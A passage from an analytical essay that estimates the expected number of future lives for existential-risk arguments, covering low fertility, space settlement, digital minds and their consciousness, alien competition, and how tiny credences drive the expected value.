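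### What happens if birth rates stay low

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that calculations like Newberry's estimate how many people a place could support, when they should estimate how many are likely to live there.

For most of history, he writes, the two numbers were close. People wanted more children than they could feed, so populations grew until food ran short. Industrial societies could support far more than eight billion people in comfort, but people now choose to have fewer children, for reasons that include women's education and employment, changing ideas about family life and declining religious belief. World fertility fell from more than five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3. In 2022 the rate was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and Brazil, 1.4 in Japan and 1.1 in South Korea.

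This objection doesn't fully apply to Newberry, whose figure of 11 billion comes from a demographic projection. But he defends holding that figure constant by pointing out that most estimates of the Earth's carrying capacity are similar or higher. Those estimates show that the Earth could probably sustain that many people, though they give no reason to expect people to have enough children to maintain the population.

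A simple calculation shows how much this matters. A population needs about 2.08 children per woman to replace itself, slightly more than two because some girls die before adulthood and slightly more boys are born than girls. If women have 1.6 children on average, each generation is 1.6 / 2.08, or about 0.77, times the size of the one before. About 130 million babies are born each year, so a generation of 30 years has about 3.9 billion births. If fertility fell to 1.6 now and stayed there, the births in each generation, in billions, would be:

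3.9 + 3.0 + 2.3 + 1.8 + … = 3.9 / (1 − 0.77) = about 17

That totals 17 billion future people, nearly four orders of magnitude below 10^14. All but about three million of them would be born in the next thousand years, so the total would be almost the same whether the Earth stayed habitable for another million years or another billion. Newberry's method multiplies duration by population as if the two were independent, but when the population is shrinking, extra centuries add very few people.

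| Children per woman, permanently | Future births |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.5 billion |
| 1.6 | 17 billion |
| 1.8 | 29 billion |
| 2.0 | 100 billion |
| 2.07 | 800 billion |

More detailed projections give similar totals. Thorstad reports that Spears and Geruso get 20 to 30 billion future births if fertility settles at 1.66, and only about 30 billion at 1.8, the most favourable rate they consider. He contrasts this with MacAskill's illustration, in which each stick figure represents ten billion people. Drawing MacAskill's future of ten billion people at a time for 500 million years would take five million figures, compared with two or three for the low-fertility future.

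Earlier projections also show that one extra child per woman could make the world's population more than ten times larger by 2200. In *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300* (2013), Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov projected that the world would have 2.3 to 2.9 billion people by 2200 if fertility settled near Europe's rate of about 1.5 children per woman, and 33 to 37 billion if it settled near 2.5, then typical of Southeast Asia and Central America. They criticised the UN's projections to 2300 for covering a much narrower range of fertility rates, and pointed to large populations where women have as few as 0.6 to 0.8 children on average.

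A total as low as 17 billion could change some of the verdicts on AI. If there is no other extinction risk, the thirty-year delay discussed earlier is justified only if N is above about 29 billion. It is therefore not justified if fertility stays at 1.6, which gives the total of 17 billion, but it easily is if N is 10^14.

Low fertility also makes disasters that leave survivors worse relative to extinction, because the population never grows back. If a disaster kills a billion of today's 8.3 billion people, about 12% of the 17 billion future births are lost as well. The total loss is about three billion lives, compared with 25 billion for extinction. Extinction is then only about eight times worse, the same ratio as when counting only people alive today. Thorstad cites work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden that reaches the related conclusion that wars and famines in the coming decades might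 have an effect on the number of future lives within one or two orders of magnitude of the effect of extinction.

He adds that, on the total view, if only 20 to 30 billion people are still to come but many more could live, raising the birth rate may do far more good than preventing extinction. Raising it could also help prevent extinction. Spears and Geruso worry that a shrinking population could become so small that it might not survive a threat that a larger one would. At 1.6 children per woman, the world would have about 40,000 people after 1,400 years, which is the top of the range that Torres gives for a minimum viable population.

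### Whether low fertility would last

These low totals all depend on fertility staying below replacement for centuries. The best evidence comes from countries where it has already been low for decades. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) look at how many children women have had by the end of their reproductive lives. This is a better guide to the long run than annual birth rates, which can drop when women postpone having children and recover when they have them later. Where this lifetime number has become low, it has not rebounded. Policies to encourage births can change annual rates a lot but the lifetime number only a little. Geruso and Spears say that future birth rates are uncertain but conclude that persistently low fertility is likely.

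This is good evidence about the next few decades and perhaps the next century, but weak evidence about the year 3000, and the low totals depend on what happens over periods that long. At 1.6 children per woman, the population would take about 240 years to fall to one billion. If fertility then returned to replacement and humanity lasted another million years, there would be about 10^13 future lives, only one order of magnitude below Newberry's main estimate. In *Long-term population projections*, Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) model futures in which fertility recovers as well as ones in which it stays low, and note that earlier long-range projections had not quantified a return to replacement.

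A return to replacement would have to be very precise, though. If each generation were just 0.1% smaller than the last, there would be about 3.9 trillion future births, however long the Earth remained habitable. A population can stay level for a million years only if births rise when it shrinks and fall when it grows. Shortages of food and land would eventually stop a population from growing, but it is less clear what would stop one from shrinking. Cheaper housing might encourage larger families, or governments might pay parents much more to have children, but neither has yet reversed the decline in a large country for long.

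Some groups already have large families, and their descendants could become most of the population. Suppose 1% of people belong to groups averaging three children per woman, while everyone else averages 1.6. If all the children stay in these groups and have families of the same size, the groups make up half the world after about 220 years. The total population falls to around 2.4 billion and then grows. But if a third of the children in each generation leave and have as few children as everyone else, the groups keep only two children per woman, which is below replacement, so they shrink too. They grow only if they keep at least 69% of their children.

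Thorstad doubts that high-fertility groups can reverse population decline. He cites evidence that fertility is falling quickly even in the highest-fertility groups and that children only partly inherit their parents' preferences about family size. He adds that such groups would need many centuries to become a large share of the population, leaving plenty of time for their norms to change. These are good reasons not to predict a recovery by 2200, but they are less convincing over a million years, because only one group would ever need to have large families and retain most of its children as members, and new groups will keep appearing.

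Technology might also make parenthood easier, for example by automating housework and childcare or extending women's fertile years. Thorstad replies that people have already had washing machines, disposable nappies, fertility treatment and much shorter working hours, and birth rates fell anyway. He also argues that even if birth rates recovered, the population would stay far below carrying capacity. That seems right if fertility settles near replacement. But if it stayed at three children per woman, the population would grow by 44% every generation and could go from 2.4 billion to 100 billion in about 300 years, at which point resource limits would matter again.

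Thorstad acknowledges that the demographic models could be wrong, and asks readers to allow for this when they estimate the population. A fairly small allowance is enough to change the expected number of future lives. If there is a 99% chance of 17 billion future lives and a 1% chance of 10^14, the expected number is about a trillion, almost all of it from the larger future. Giving the larger future a 10% chance raises the expected number to about 10^13. The two futures contribute equally when the chance of the larger one is about one in 6,000.

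Low fertility can therefore be the most likely outcome and still be a poor basis for N. Someone who finds Thorstad's argument persuasive but gives a lasting recovery a 1% to 10% chance should lower Newberry's 10^14 by one or two orders of magnitude. Lowering it by nearly four requires being almost certain that no recovery will ever last, and a few decades of low birth rates can't justify that much confidence.

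## Estimating future lives with space settlement and digital minds

If humanity never leaves the Earth, the estimates above are at most about 10^17 lives. Settling space and building digital minds raise them to between 10^27 and 10^58. Most of the increase comes from access to more energy, because the Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as the Earth receives, and people might be able to reach 10^20 or more other stars.

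These figures are estimates of how many lives could be supported, rather than forecasts of how many there will be. Anders Sandberg, who studies how much a civilisation could achieve, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he tries to find the limits because nobody knows what goals future people will have, which makes the future hard to predict.

### People throughout the Solar System

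Newberry assumes that sunlight sets the limit. He has 11 billion people living on the light that reaches one planet, so the Sun's whole output should support two billion times as many:

11 billion × 2 billion = about 2 × 10^19 lives per century

His minimum duration is a million years, the same as for the Earth, since settling other places wouldn't stop people living here. His maximum is five billion years, which is how long the Sun will keep burning steadily. He treats every duration in between as equally likely, so the average is 2.5 billion years, or 25 million centuries:

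2 × 10^19 × 2.5 × 10^7 = 5 × 10^26 lives

He rounds this to 10^27. The total isn't very sensitive to the assumption that all durations are equally likely, which may look generous because it gives humanity an 80% chance of lasting more than a billion years. If each order of magnitude were equally likely instead, the average would be about 590 million years and the total would fall by a factor of only four.

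Most of these people would live in habitats built in open space. They would have plenty of power, since the Sun's output shared among 2 × 10^19 people is 20 megawatts each. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) puts humanity's present consumption at 12 trillion watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts each. Building material would be scarcer. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg 2013) describes how machines could take Mercury apart, but Mercury's mass comes to about 16 tonnes per person, less than a family house weighs. Newberry's figure therefore probably requires dismantling more than one planet.

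It also requires people to have enough children. At three children per woman, the population could grow from 11 billion to 2 × 10^19 in about 1,800 years, a tiny fraction of the 2.5 billion years available. At 1.6 children per woman, it would shrink no matter how much room there was. Thorstad's objection that people may not fill the space available to them is stronger here than for Earth alone, because the present population is much further below capacity.

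### How far people could travel

The expansion of the universe limits how far settlement could spread beyond the Solar System. Distant galaxies are moving away from us at an increasing rate, and each year a few of them pass out of reach even for light. Ord calculates that a light signal leaving the Earth today could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years. This region, which he calls the affectable universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe, and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars.

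Slower spacecraft could reach less of the affectable universe, because the volume within range depends on the cube of their speed. At a steady 10% of the speed of light, they could reach only a thousandth of it. At less than about 0.2%, they might never escape the Milky Way.

Setting out late would put surprisingly few galaxies out of reach. About three become unreachable each year, or one in five billion of those reachable now. That rate is a fifth of the 10^-9 used for c in the delay calculation. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of a billion years about 20%.

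These distances depend on dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeping a constant density. Ord says the measurements fit this assumption but don't rule out the alternatives. If the expansion eventually stopped accelerating, there might be no limit to the number of galaxies within reach. If dark energy grew stronger, it could tear galaxies, planets and finally atoms apart, leaving civilisation much less time.

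Armstrong and Sandberg design a probe that could reach another galaxy, using only known physics and assuming that people will learn to copy anything found in nature and be able to automate any task. The probe carries a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself from local material. They give the replicator a mass of 30 grams, including the AI that runs it, reasoning that an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak tree.

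Solar collectors made from Mercury would power the probe launches. The machines would start with one square kilometre of panels and use the electricity to mine more of the planet, build more panels and launch them into orbit around the Sun. Because each round of collectors would power a larger one, they would use up Mercury in about 31 years. Magnetic launchers would then fire at least two probes at every reachable galaxy, or 40 at the highest speed, where a grain of dust could destroy a probe. Each probe would use a rocket to slow down on arrival.

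| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Collecting time, 30-gram replicator | Collecting time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The collecting time is how long the collectors would need to gather enough energy for all the launches. (Ord's cube rule would give about 2.5 billion galaxies at half the speed of light, far more than the 116 million here. But Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast and lose speed as space expands, and their count includes only bright galaxies.)

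The case for feasibility requires a machine that can replicate itself and still work after millions of years in the cold. Nobody has built a machine that does either. The case doesn't depend on the 30-gram figure, the most speculative number in the design, because a replicator nearly 17 million times heavier would add only a few thousand years of preparation to a journey of billions. Newberry reasonably gives this theoretical evidence less weight than the evidence for travel between stars, since the two Voyager probes have already left the Solar System.

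The probe design also matters for the choice between building advanced AI and never building it, because the probes need AI or something that can do the same job, such as a modified animal brain. Without either, people would have to travel between galaxies themselves, which Ord thinks would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. So anyone who uses an intergalactic figure for the future without AI needs to explain how people would get there.

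### People throughout the galaxy and the reachable universe

Bostrom's calculation in *Superintelligence* fills planets. He estimates that probes could reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars, depending on whether they travel at 50% or 99% of the speed of light. He supposes that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or that people could make habitable, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. With lifetimes of a century, that is ten million generations:

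10^20 stars × 0.1 × 10^9 people × 10^7 centuries = 10^35 lives

With 10^18 stars, the same calculation gives 10^33 lives. His figures in *Astronomical Waste*, published eleven years earlier, allowed for 10^23 people alive at any one time in the Virgo Supercluster, compared with 10^28 here.

Newberry assumes that people get their energy from starlight instead of living on planets, which allows for a far larger population. Bostrom's assumptions average out at 100 million people per star, while Newberry estimates that the Solar System could hold 2 × 10^19. Bostrom himself noted that free-floating habitats would raise his total by many orders of magnitude.

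For the Milky Way, Newberry multiplies his Solar System figure by the number of stars, which is at least 100 billion. That should give 2 × 10^30 lives per century. He gives 10^25, which looks like a mistake, because he multiplies by the same number of stars correctly when he counts digital minds. For duration, he starts with the ten trillion years until new stars almost stop forming. He halves this to get an average, then halves it again because space might be unstable and collapse. That leaves 2.5 trillion years, or 2.5 × 10^10 centuries. His inputs therefore give 5 × 10^40 lives, far more than the 10^35 or 10^36 he published.

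The same slip affects the estimate for the affectable universe. Newberry assumes that people reach four billion galaxies on average, each as populous as the Milky Way. His table gives 10^45 lives, while his text gives 10^46, partly because the text uses a duration of 50 trillion years instead of 2.5 trillion. Correcting the slip and using the shorter duration gives 2 × 10^50 lives.

But these larger totals are too high for a different reason. They assume the stars will shine at their present rate for 2.5 trillion years, although the Sun has only about five billion years left. Ord says stars will turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light. With 100 billion stars averaging half the Sun's mass, the Milky Way can therefore give off at most about 9 × 10^54 joules. Newberry's estimate would require the galaxy to supply 3 × 10^57 joules, more than 300 times as much. Counting only the lives that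 the available light could support reduces the total to about 10^38 for the Milky Way and about 6 × 10^47 for the affectable universe.

This isn't an absolute limit, since starlight is an inefficient way to get energy out of matter. According to Ord, matter spiralling into a black hole releases 5.7% of its mass as light. A civilisation that could use this would have at least 57 times as much energy from the same stars. It might also find fuel elsewhere, but 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread very thinly between the galaxies.

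These corrections don't change the result of the delay calculation, which is the same for every N above about 10^24. They are relevant to anyone quoting one of the figures, and they show that even published exponents need checking.

### Counting digital minds by their energy

A digital mind would need no food, air or living space, so the same energy might support many more digital minds than humans. Newberry assumes that computers could run a conscious mind on about 20 watts, the power a human brain uses, and that 1% of the available power goes to running minds.

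About 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. One per cent of that, divided by 20 watts, would run 85 trillion minds at a time. Newberry gets 140 trillion because a footnote divides by 12 watts instead of 20. The choice makes little difference here, as both results round to 10^14. (His text gives the Earth's total sunlight as 1,730 terawatts, which is already the 1% share. Taking 1% again would leave fewer than a trillion minds.)

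For the Solar System, the calculation is:

1% × 3.8 × 10^26 watts / 20 watts = 2 × 10^23 minds at a time

Multiplying by 100 billion stars gives 2 × 10^34 minds for the Milky Way. Multiplying again by eight billion galaxies, twice the number Newberry uses for biological people, gives about 10^44 minds for the affectable universe. Newberry counts each mind as one life per century.

The table compares his published totals with the totals I get by multiplying his inputs. The last column also limits the energy to the starlight that will ever exist. This limit doesn't change the totals for the Earth and the Solar System, because neither scenario outlasts the Sun.

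| Scenario | Newberry's published figure | His inputs multiplied out | Limited by total starlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds, Earth | 10^18 | 10^18 | 10^18 |
| People, Solar System | 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Digital minds, Solar System | 10^30 | 5 × 10^30 | 5 × 10^30 |
| People, Milky Way | 10^35 to 10^36 | 5 × 10^40 | 10^38 |
| Digital minds, Milky Way | 10^45 | 5 × 10^44 | 10^42 |
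| People, affectable universe | 10^45 to 10^46 | 2 × 10^50 | 6 × 10^47 |
| Digital minds, affectable universe | 10^54 | 4 × 10^54 | 10^52 |

Once the slip is corrected, digital minds outnumber people by roughly 10,000 to one at every scale beyond the Earth. The ratio follows from the assumptions that a person gets 20 megawatts, a million times the 20 watts a digital mind gets, and that only 1% of the power goes to digital minds. Giving them all of it would make the ratio a million to one.

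### Counting digital minds by their computation

Bostrom starts from the number of calculations that the reachable stars could power. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as Landauer's limit, which is lower at colder temperatures. A computer running close to that limit on the whole output of a star like the Sun could perform about 10^47 operations a second. A typical star shines for about 10^18 seconds, so:

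10^20 stars × 10^47 operations per second × 10^18 seconds = 10^85 operations

He then supposes that these computers run emulations, which are detailed simulations of human brains. He allows 10^18 operations a second for each. A hundred years is about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so one life takes roughly 10^27 operations:

10^85 / 10^27 = 10^58 lives

The result is inversely proportional to the computation each mind needs, which nobody knows. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports an argument that the human brain performs about 10^15 floating-point operations a second. Bostrom used 10^18. With 10^15 he would have got 10^61 lives, and with 10^21, which an emulation might need if it had to track the chemistry inside every neuron, he would have got 10^55.

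Dividing 10^85 by a brain estimate in floating-point operations gives far too many lives, because the units differ. Bostrom's operations are elementary steps such as erasing a bit, and one floating-point operation can take hundreds or thousands of those. Converting 10^15 floating-point operations into elementary steps gives about 10^17 or 10^18, which brings the total back to around 10^58 or 10^59 lives.

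Bostrom's 10^58 is about 10,000 times Newberry's published 10^54, even though Newberry's scenario has more stars and lasts much longer. The difference is mainly because Bostrom assumes much more efficient computers. At 10^47 operations a second from 10^26 watts, one of his emulations would run on about a thousandth of a watt, while each of Newberry's digital minds uses 20 watts. Bostrom also gives digital minds all of the available power, while Newberry gives them 1%. Newberry's energy method avoids guessing how much computation a mind needs, but it assumes that computers will match the brain's efficiency and never greatly exceed it.

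Physics might allow even more than 10^58 lives. Since Landauer's limit falls with temperature, a civilisation could store its energy and wait for the universe to cool. Ord says the temperature will stop falling after about 1.4 trillion years, at around 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero. It is now 2.7 degrees, so the same energy could in theory do more than 10^30 times as much computing. He expects other limits to apply long before that, because it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably at such temperatures. He also notes that other researchers have questioned the strategy.

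### Whether digital minds would be conscious

If brain emulations feel nothing, running 10^58 of them adds nothing to N on most views of what matters. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts about this in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about systems that could benefit or be harmed at least about as much as a typical human.

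| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% |
| Will anyone ever create one? | 73% |
| Will one exist by 2030? | 20% |
| Will one exist by 2040? | 40% |
| Will one exist by 2050? | 50% |
| Will one exist by 2100? | 65% |
| How long after the first until their combined capacity for welfare equals that of a billion humans? | 5 years |
| The same, for a trillion humans | 10 years |

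For the last two questions, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system and would exist by 2040. That assumption makes rapid growth more likely, because whatever produced the first digital mind would still be operating. Some participants expected far slower growth. Among those who didn't answer "never", the average time to reach a trillion was about 500 years.

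Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important, and the differences between groups give some reason to worry about this. The median probability given to a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among both the digital-minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they had the least professional stake in the subject.

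Participants who thought digital minds were possible mostly argued that consciousness depends on how a brain works, not on what it is made of. In one version of the argument, a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. The person would go on thinking and behaving as before, so it would be strange if their experience disappeared along the way. Sceptics replied that experience might need a living body or brain, or that nobody may have thought of the right theory of consciousness yet.

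The replacement argument supports Bostrom's figure better than it supports a forecast of the next few decades. His 10^58 lives are brain emulations, the kind of computer system that participants thought most likely to be capable of experience. But participants expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems, whose inner workings need not resemble a brain's.

Moderate doubt about whether computers can be conscious has little effect on the size of N. A 73% chance instead of certainty lowers the expected figure by about a quarter, and even a 1% chance lowers it by only two of its 58 orders of magnitude. Only someone practically certain that computers can't be conscious would use the biological figures instead.

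Doubt about whether the lives would be good matters more, because bad lives would count against survival. The experts disagreed about whether existing would be better or worse for digital minds than never existing, although they leaned slightly towards better. Some thought designers would make them happy, or that they could adjust their own minds. Others expected people to neglect their welfare, or thought training might involve intense suffering.

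### Copies, fast minds and long lives

Digital minds are harder to count than people, who each have one body and live at roughly the same speed. Computers could run a thousand identical copies of a mind, all having the same thoughts at the same moment. That is a thousand lives if each copy counts, but it may be only one if what matters is the number of different experiences. Bostrom's figure assumes that every emulation counts. Someone who rejects that assumption would need to estimate how many distinct lives the same computers could run.

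It can also be unclear where one digital mind ends and another begins. Caviola and Saad considered giving participants a rule for this but couldn't find a suitable one. One participant thought current language models might already have experiences, spread thinly over a vast number of brief moments. Others imagined a whole data centre having a single experience that might matter more than any human's.

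The number of digital lives also depends on whether time is measured subjectively or by the clock. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through a century of experience in about five weeks. Speed doesn't affect Bostrom's total because he measures lives in subjective years, and a faster mind uses more operations per second but finishes sooner. Some participants in the survey suggested that clock time might matter instead. If so, slowing every mind tenfold would let the same computers run ten times as many minds for the same number of years, which would raise the total tenfold, and slowing them further would raise it again. This is a reason to prefer subjective time, because otherwise the best future would be one in which minds hardly think at all.

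Digital minds would not need to die after a hundred years, so the 10^58 "lives" are really 10^58 centuries of human-like experience. Those centuries could be divided among 10^58 people who each live for a century or 10^52 people who each live for a hundred million years. The division may make no difference on the total view, but it would matter to anyone who thinks a longer life is worth more or less than several shorter ones of the same total length.

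### Whether anyone would run so many minds

Thorstad's evidence about birth rates doesn't apply directly to digital minds, because nobody has to bear or raise them and copying one could take seconds. The number of digital minds would depend on what their owners wanted, what the law allowed, and perhaps whether the minds could copy themselves.

Some participants in Caviola and Saad's survey expected very large numbers of digital minds, because anyone with enough computing power to create one would probably have enough to run many. They also thought that businesses might want digital minds as workers or companions, and that some people might create happy ones because they thought it was good. Others expected demand to run out or governments to restrict the creation of digital minds. Useful work may not require experience, so a future civilisation might also rely on machines that feel nothing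 for all of its work. It could then use the energy of a billion galaxies and still contain almost no conscious beings.

The survey is also a poor guide to numbers like 10^58, because its questions stopped at the equivalent of a trillion humans. It reports an argument that a trillion digital minds would need about 10^27 floating-point operations a second, and that this much computing power might be available when the first digital mind appears. A trillion digital minds would be about 120 for every human, a huge change for people alive at the time, but still some 32 orders of magnitude below the 10^44 minds existing at once in Newberry's largest scenario.

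The total is proportional to the share of resources that goes to minds. Newberry's 1% is a guess, and he invites readers to replace it with their own. If the real share were one part in a trillion, Bostrom's total would still be 10^46. But multiplying by a small share doesn't account for the possibility that the share is zero, which could happen if future people decided that creating digital minds was wrong and were able to enforce a ban. That possibility needs to be a separate scenario with its own probability.

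### Whether other civilisations would take a share

Bostrom's figure assumes that there are no other civilisations. If others are also spreading through space, humanity will get only the region it reaches first. Ord points out that, in a large enough universe with no limit on travel, humanity's expansion is bound to be limited in this way eventually, however rarely civilisations arise.

Robin Hanson and three co-authors have argued that such neighbours would explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. If civilisations that expand quickly and visibly, which they call loud aliens, will soon fill most of space, there will be little room for newcomers like us to appear later. (Their 2021 paper is among the studies cited in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), which deals with civilisations spreading across these distances.)

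The discount depends on how far humanity expands before it meets another civilization. If other civilizations stop it in every direction at half the distance it could otherwise have reached, it gets an eighth of the volume. If they stop it at a tenth of the distance, it gets a thousandth, and 10^58 lives become 10^55. Even if humanity were confined to the Milky Way, the starlight there could support about 10^42 digital minds on Newberry's other assumptions. Competition could therefore remove about ten orders of magnitude from the largest energy-based figure and still leave an enormous number of future lives.

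The absence of any sign of other civilisations is some evidence that none are nearby. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that civilisations in about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had launched probes at half the speed of light two billion years ago. Apparently none did. One explanation is that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would leave more room for humanity. Another is that civilisations tend to destroy themselves before they can spread, in which case the large estimates count lives that space could support but that will probably never exist. Travel between galaxies could also be much harder than these calculations assume.

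It tells us less about more distant rivals. As Ord explains, we couldn't see a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light until it had come halfway to us, and one travelling at nearly the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as we could detect it.

Alien civilisations also affect how much would be lost if humanity went extinct, because they might settle the space that humanity leaves empty. Whether their lives would make up for the missing human ones is much the same question as whether AI successors count after a takeover. If alien lives count fully, and aliens would eventually fill nine-tenths of the region that humanity would have settled, then N is only a tenth of the lives that humanity would have had there.

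## Combining the scenarios into one expected number

The estimates so far describe different futures. Combining them into one expected N means giving each future a probability, multiplying it by the number of lives in that future, and adding up the results. The futures must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. "Humanity settles the Solar System" therefore has to mean that it goes no further, or the galactic futures would be counted twice.

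The table works through an example with four futures. Their sizes come from the published range, but the probabilities are invented.

| Future | Probability | Future lives | Probability × lives | Total without this future or any larger one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking population on Earth | 60% | 10^11 | 6 × 10^10 | 0 |
| Stable population on Earth | 35% | 10^14 | 3.5 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^10 |
| People throughout the Solar System | 4.9% | 10^27 | 4.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^13 |
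| Digital minds throughout the Milky Way | 0.1% | 10^45 | 10^42 | 4.9 × 10^25 |

The expected number, or mean, is 10^42. The median is 10^11, because the smallest future has more than half the probability. There is a 99.9% chance the true number is at least a million billion times smaller than the mean.

Nearly all of the total comes from the last row. Without it, the mean falls by about 16 orders of magnitude, to 4.9 × 10^25. Moving 30 percentage points of probability between the two Earth-bound futures would not visibly change the mean, but cutting the last row's probability from 0.1% to 0.01% would divide it by ten. An error in the size of the largest future also changes the mean almost proportionally. If total starlight limits the Milky Way to 10^42 digital minds, as calculated above, the mean falls to 10^39.

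The expected number therefore depends heavily on which futures the calculation includes. The blog Cold Takes uses a one-line version, in which a 1% chance of 10^18 lives gives an expected 10^16. That leaves out digital minds. Adding a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10^45 lives would raise the total to about 10^33, and the original 1% chance would contribute almost nothing to it.

### How Greaves and MacAskill get to 10^24

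Greaves and MacAskill list six of Newberry's scenarios, but they don't assign a probability to each one and add up the results. They argue that the total must be large whatever the probabilities are. A 50% chance of no future people only halves the expected number. Replacing ten billion people per century for one million years with a 1% chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years multiplies the expected number by about a hundred.

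Their main example is the Milky Way. Newberry estimates that it could hold 10^36 biological people, so a credence (degree of belief) of 0.01% in that future contributes 10^32 lives. From this they conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24, though they think the true minimum is substantially higher. The 10^24 figure is their judgement about what is reasonable, since no calculation in the paper produces it. A one-in-a-trillion credence in filling the Milky Way would give the same figure, as would a 0.1% credence in filling the Solar System.

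The two lower figures, which they use as checks, do correspond to particular beliefs. The 10^14 is Newberry's Earth-bound figure, and the 10^18 follows from a one-in-a-billion credence in biological people filling the Solar System and zero credence in digital minds or wider settlement. They then calculate the expected number of lives $100 would save under each figure, and compare the results with the 0.025 lives saved by $100 spent on bednets.

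| Use of the money | Lives per $100 at N = 10^24 | At N = 10^18 | At N = 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing health systems for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

All three beat bednets if N is 10^18, but only AI safety does if N is 10^14. The AI row has the weakest evidence for its other inputs. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for it, and rely on their own judgement that a billion dollars would prevent at least 1% of AI catastrophes. Lowering N to 10^14 removes the dependence on speculative futures, but their conclusion then depends on a speculative estimate of what the money can do.

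### Whether a tiny credence can be too small

The case for 10^24 expected lives requires a reason to think the probability of space settlement isn't practically zero. Greaves and MacAskill argue that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain settlement won't happen, because science has found no obstacle to it or to digital minds. They ask readers to compare how surprised they would be to learn that civilisation has spread across many solar systems with how surprised they would be to win the lottery. The odds of winning a big jackpot are one in tens of millions or worse. Even a one-in-100-million credence in the Milky Way future would contribute 10^28 expected lives, which is 10,000 times 10^24.

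But the thought experiment describes a much easier event than the calculation does. Spreading across many solar systems might mean settling a thousand of them, while the figure of 10^36 requires people to fill the galaxy and keep it full for trillions of years. A reader who wouldn't be surprised by the first could still be very surprised by the second. Newberry similarly argues that settling the Solar System will eventually be viable, but he accepts that people should be less confident about filling it to capacity.

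Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a more general reason to avoid credences close to zero. An argument that an event is extremely unlikely gives the probability of that event only if the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if flawed) × P(flawed)

The formula that Ord and colleagues applied to catastrophes also works for space settlement. Suppose someone argues that humanity has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of filling the Milky Way. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of filling the galaxy if it is, the overall probability is about one in a million. The contribution to N rises from 10^24 to 10^30. Flaws at that rate are quite plausible. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which implies that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would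 be retracted if they all received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals.

Nobody has evidence for the second one-in-a-thousand figure, the chance of settlement if the argument against it fails. If that chance were one in a billion, the overall probability would be about one in a trillion. The formula shows that people need a very reliable argument to justify an extremely low credence, but it can't set a minimum credence by itself.

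The main objection to this procedure is that no observation distinguishes a credence of 10^-4 in filling the Milky Way from one of 10^-12, yet the first gives 10^32 expected lives and the second 10^24. We can check 70% forecasts by counting how often they come true, but nobody can check one-in-a-trillion forecasts that way.

People's stated beliefs are also unstable when probabilities are this small. In a survey of college graduates, the Forecasting Research Institute found a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by 2100. When it gave people from the same sample some examples of low probabilities and asked for odds, the median fell to about one in 15 million. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought that experts and skilled forecasters were probably less affected, but added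 that forecasting of low probabilities is very little studied. If the probabilities people gave to galactic settlement shifted as much with the wording, N would change by almost six orders of magnitude.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to a similar complaint about estimates of AI risk by arguing that risk managers routinely have to rely on imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from expert judgement. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. When people can't avoid a choice, doing nothing is one of the options, and they have to compare the options using whatever information they have. That is a good reason to make an estimate but a weaker reason to trust a particular exponent, since the engineers at least had a physical component to test.

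The blog post *against longtermism*, which responds to an earlier draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, objects that people can justify any conclusion by fiddling with the numbers. Greaves and MacAskill express some sympathy with the worry that their probabilities are arbitrary, and call the issue contentious. They reply that a set of credences can be unreasonable even if no watertight argument rules it out.

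But the lack of evidence doesn't favour a small N. Someone would need a credence of about 10^-22 in the Milky Way scenario to bring its contribution down to 10^14, the level of an Earth-bound future. If the evidence is too poor to tell 10^-4 from 10^-12, it is also too poor to support 10^-22. The objection is strongest against reporting a single exponent, whether high or low.

### Checking Newberry's sceptical reader

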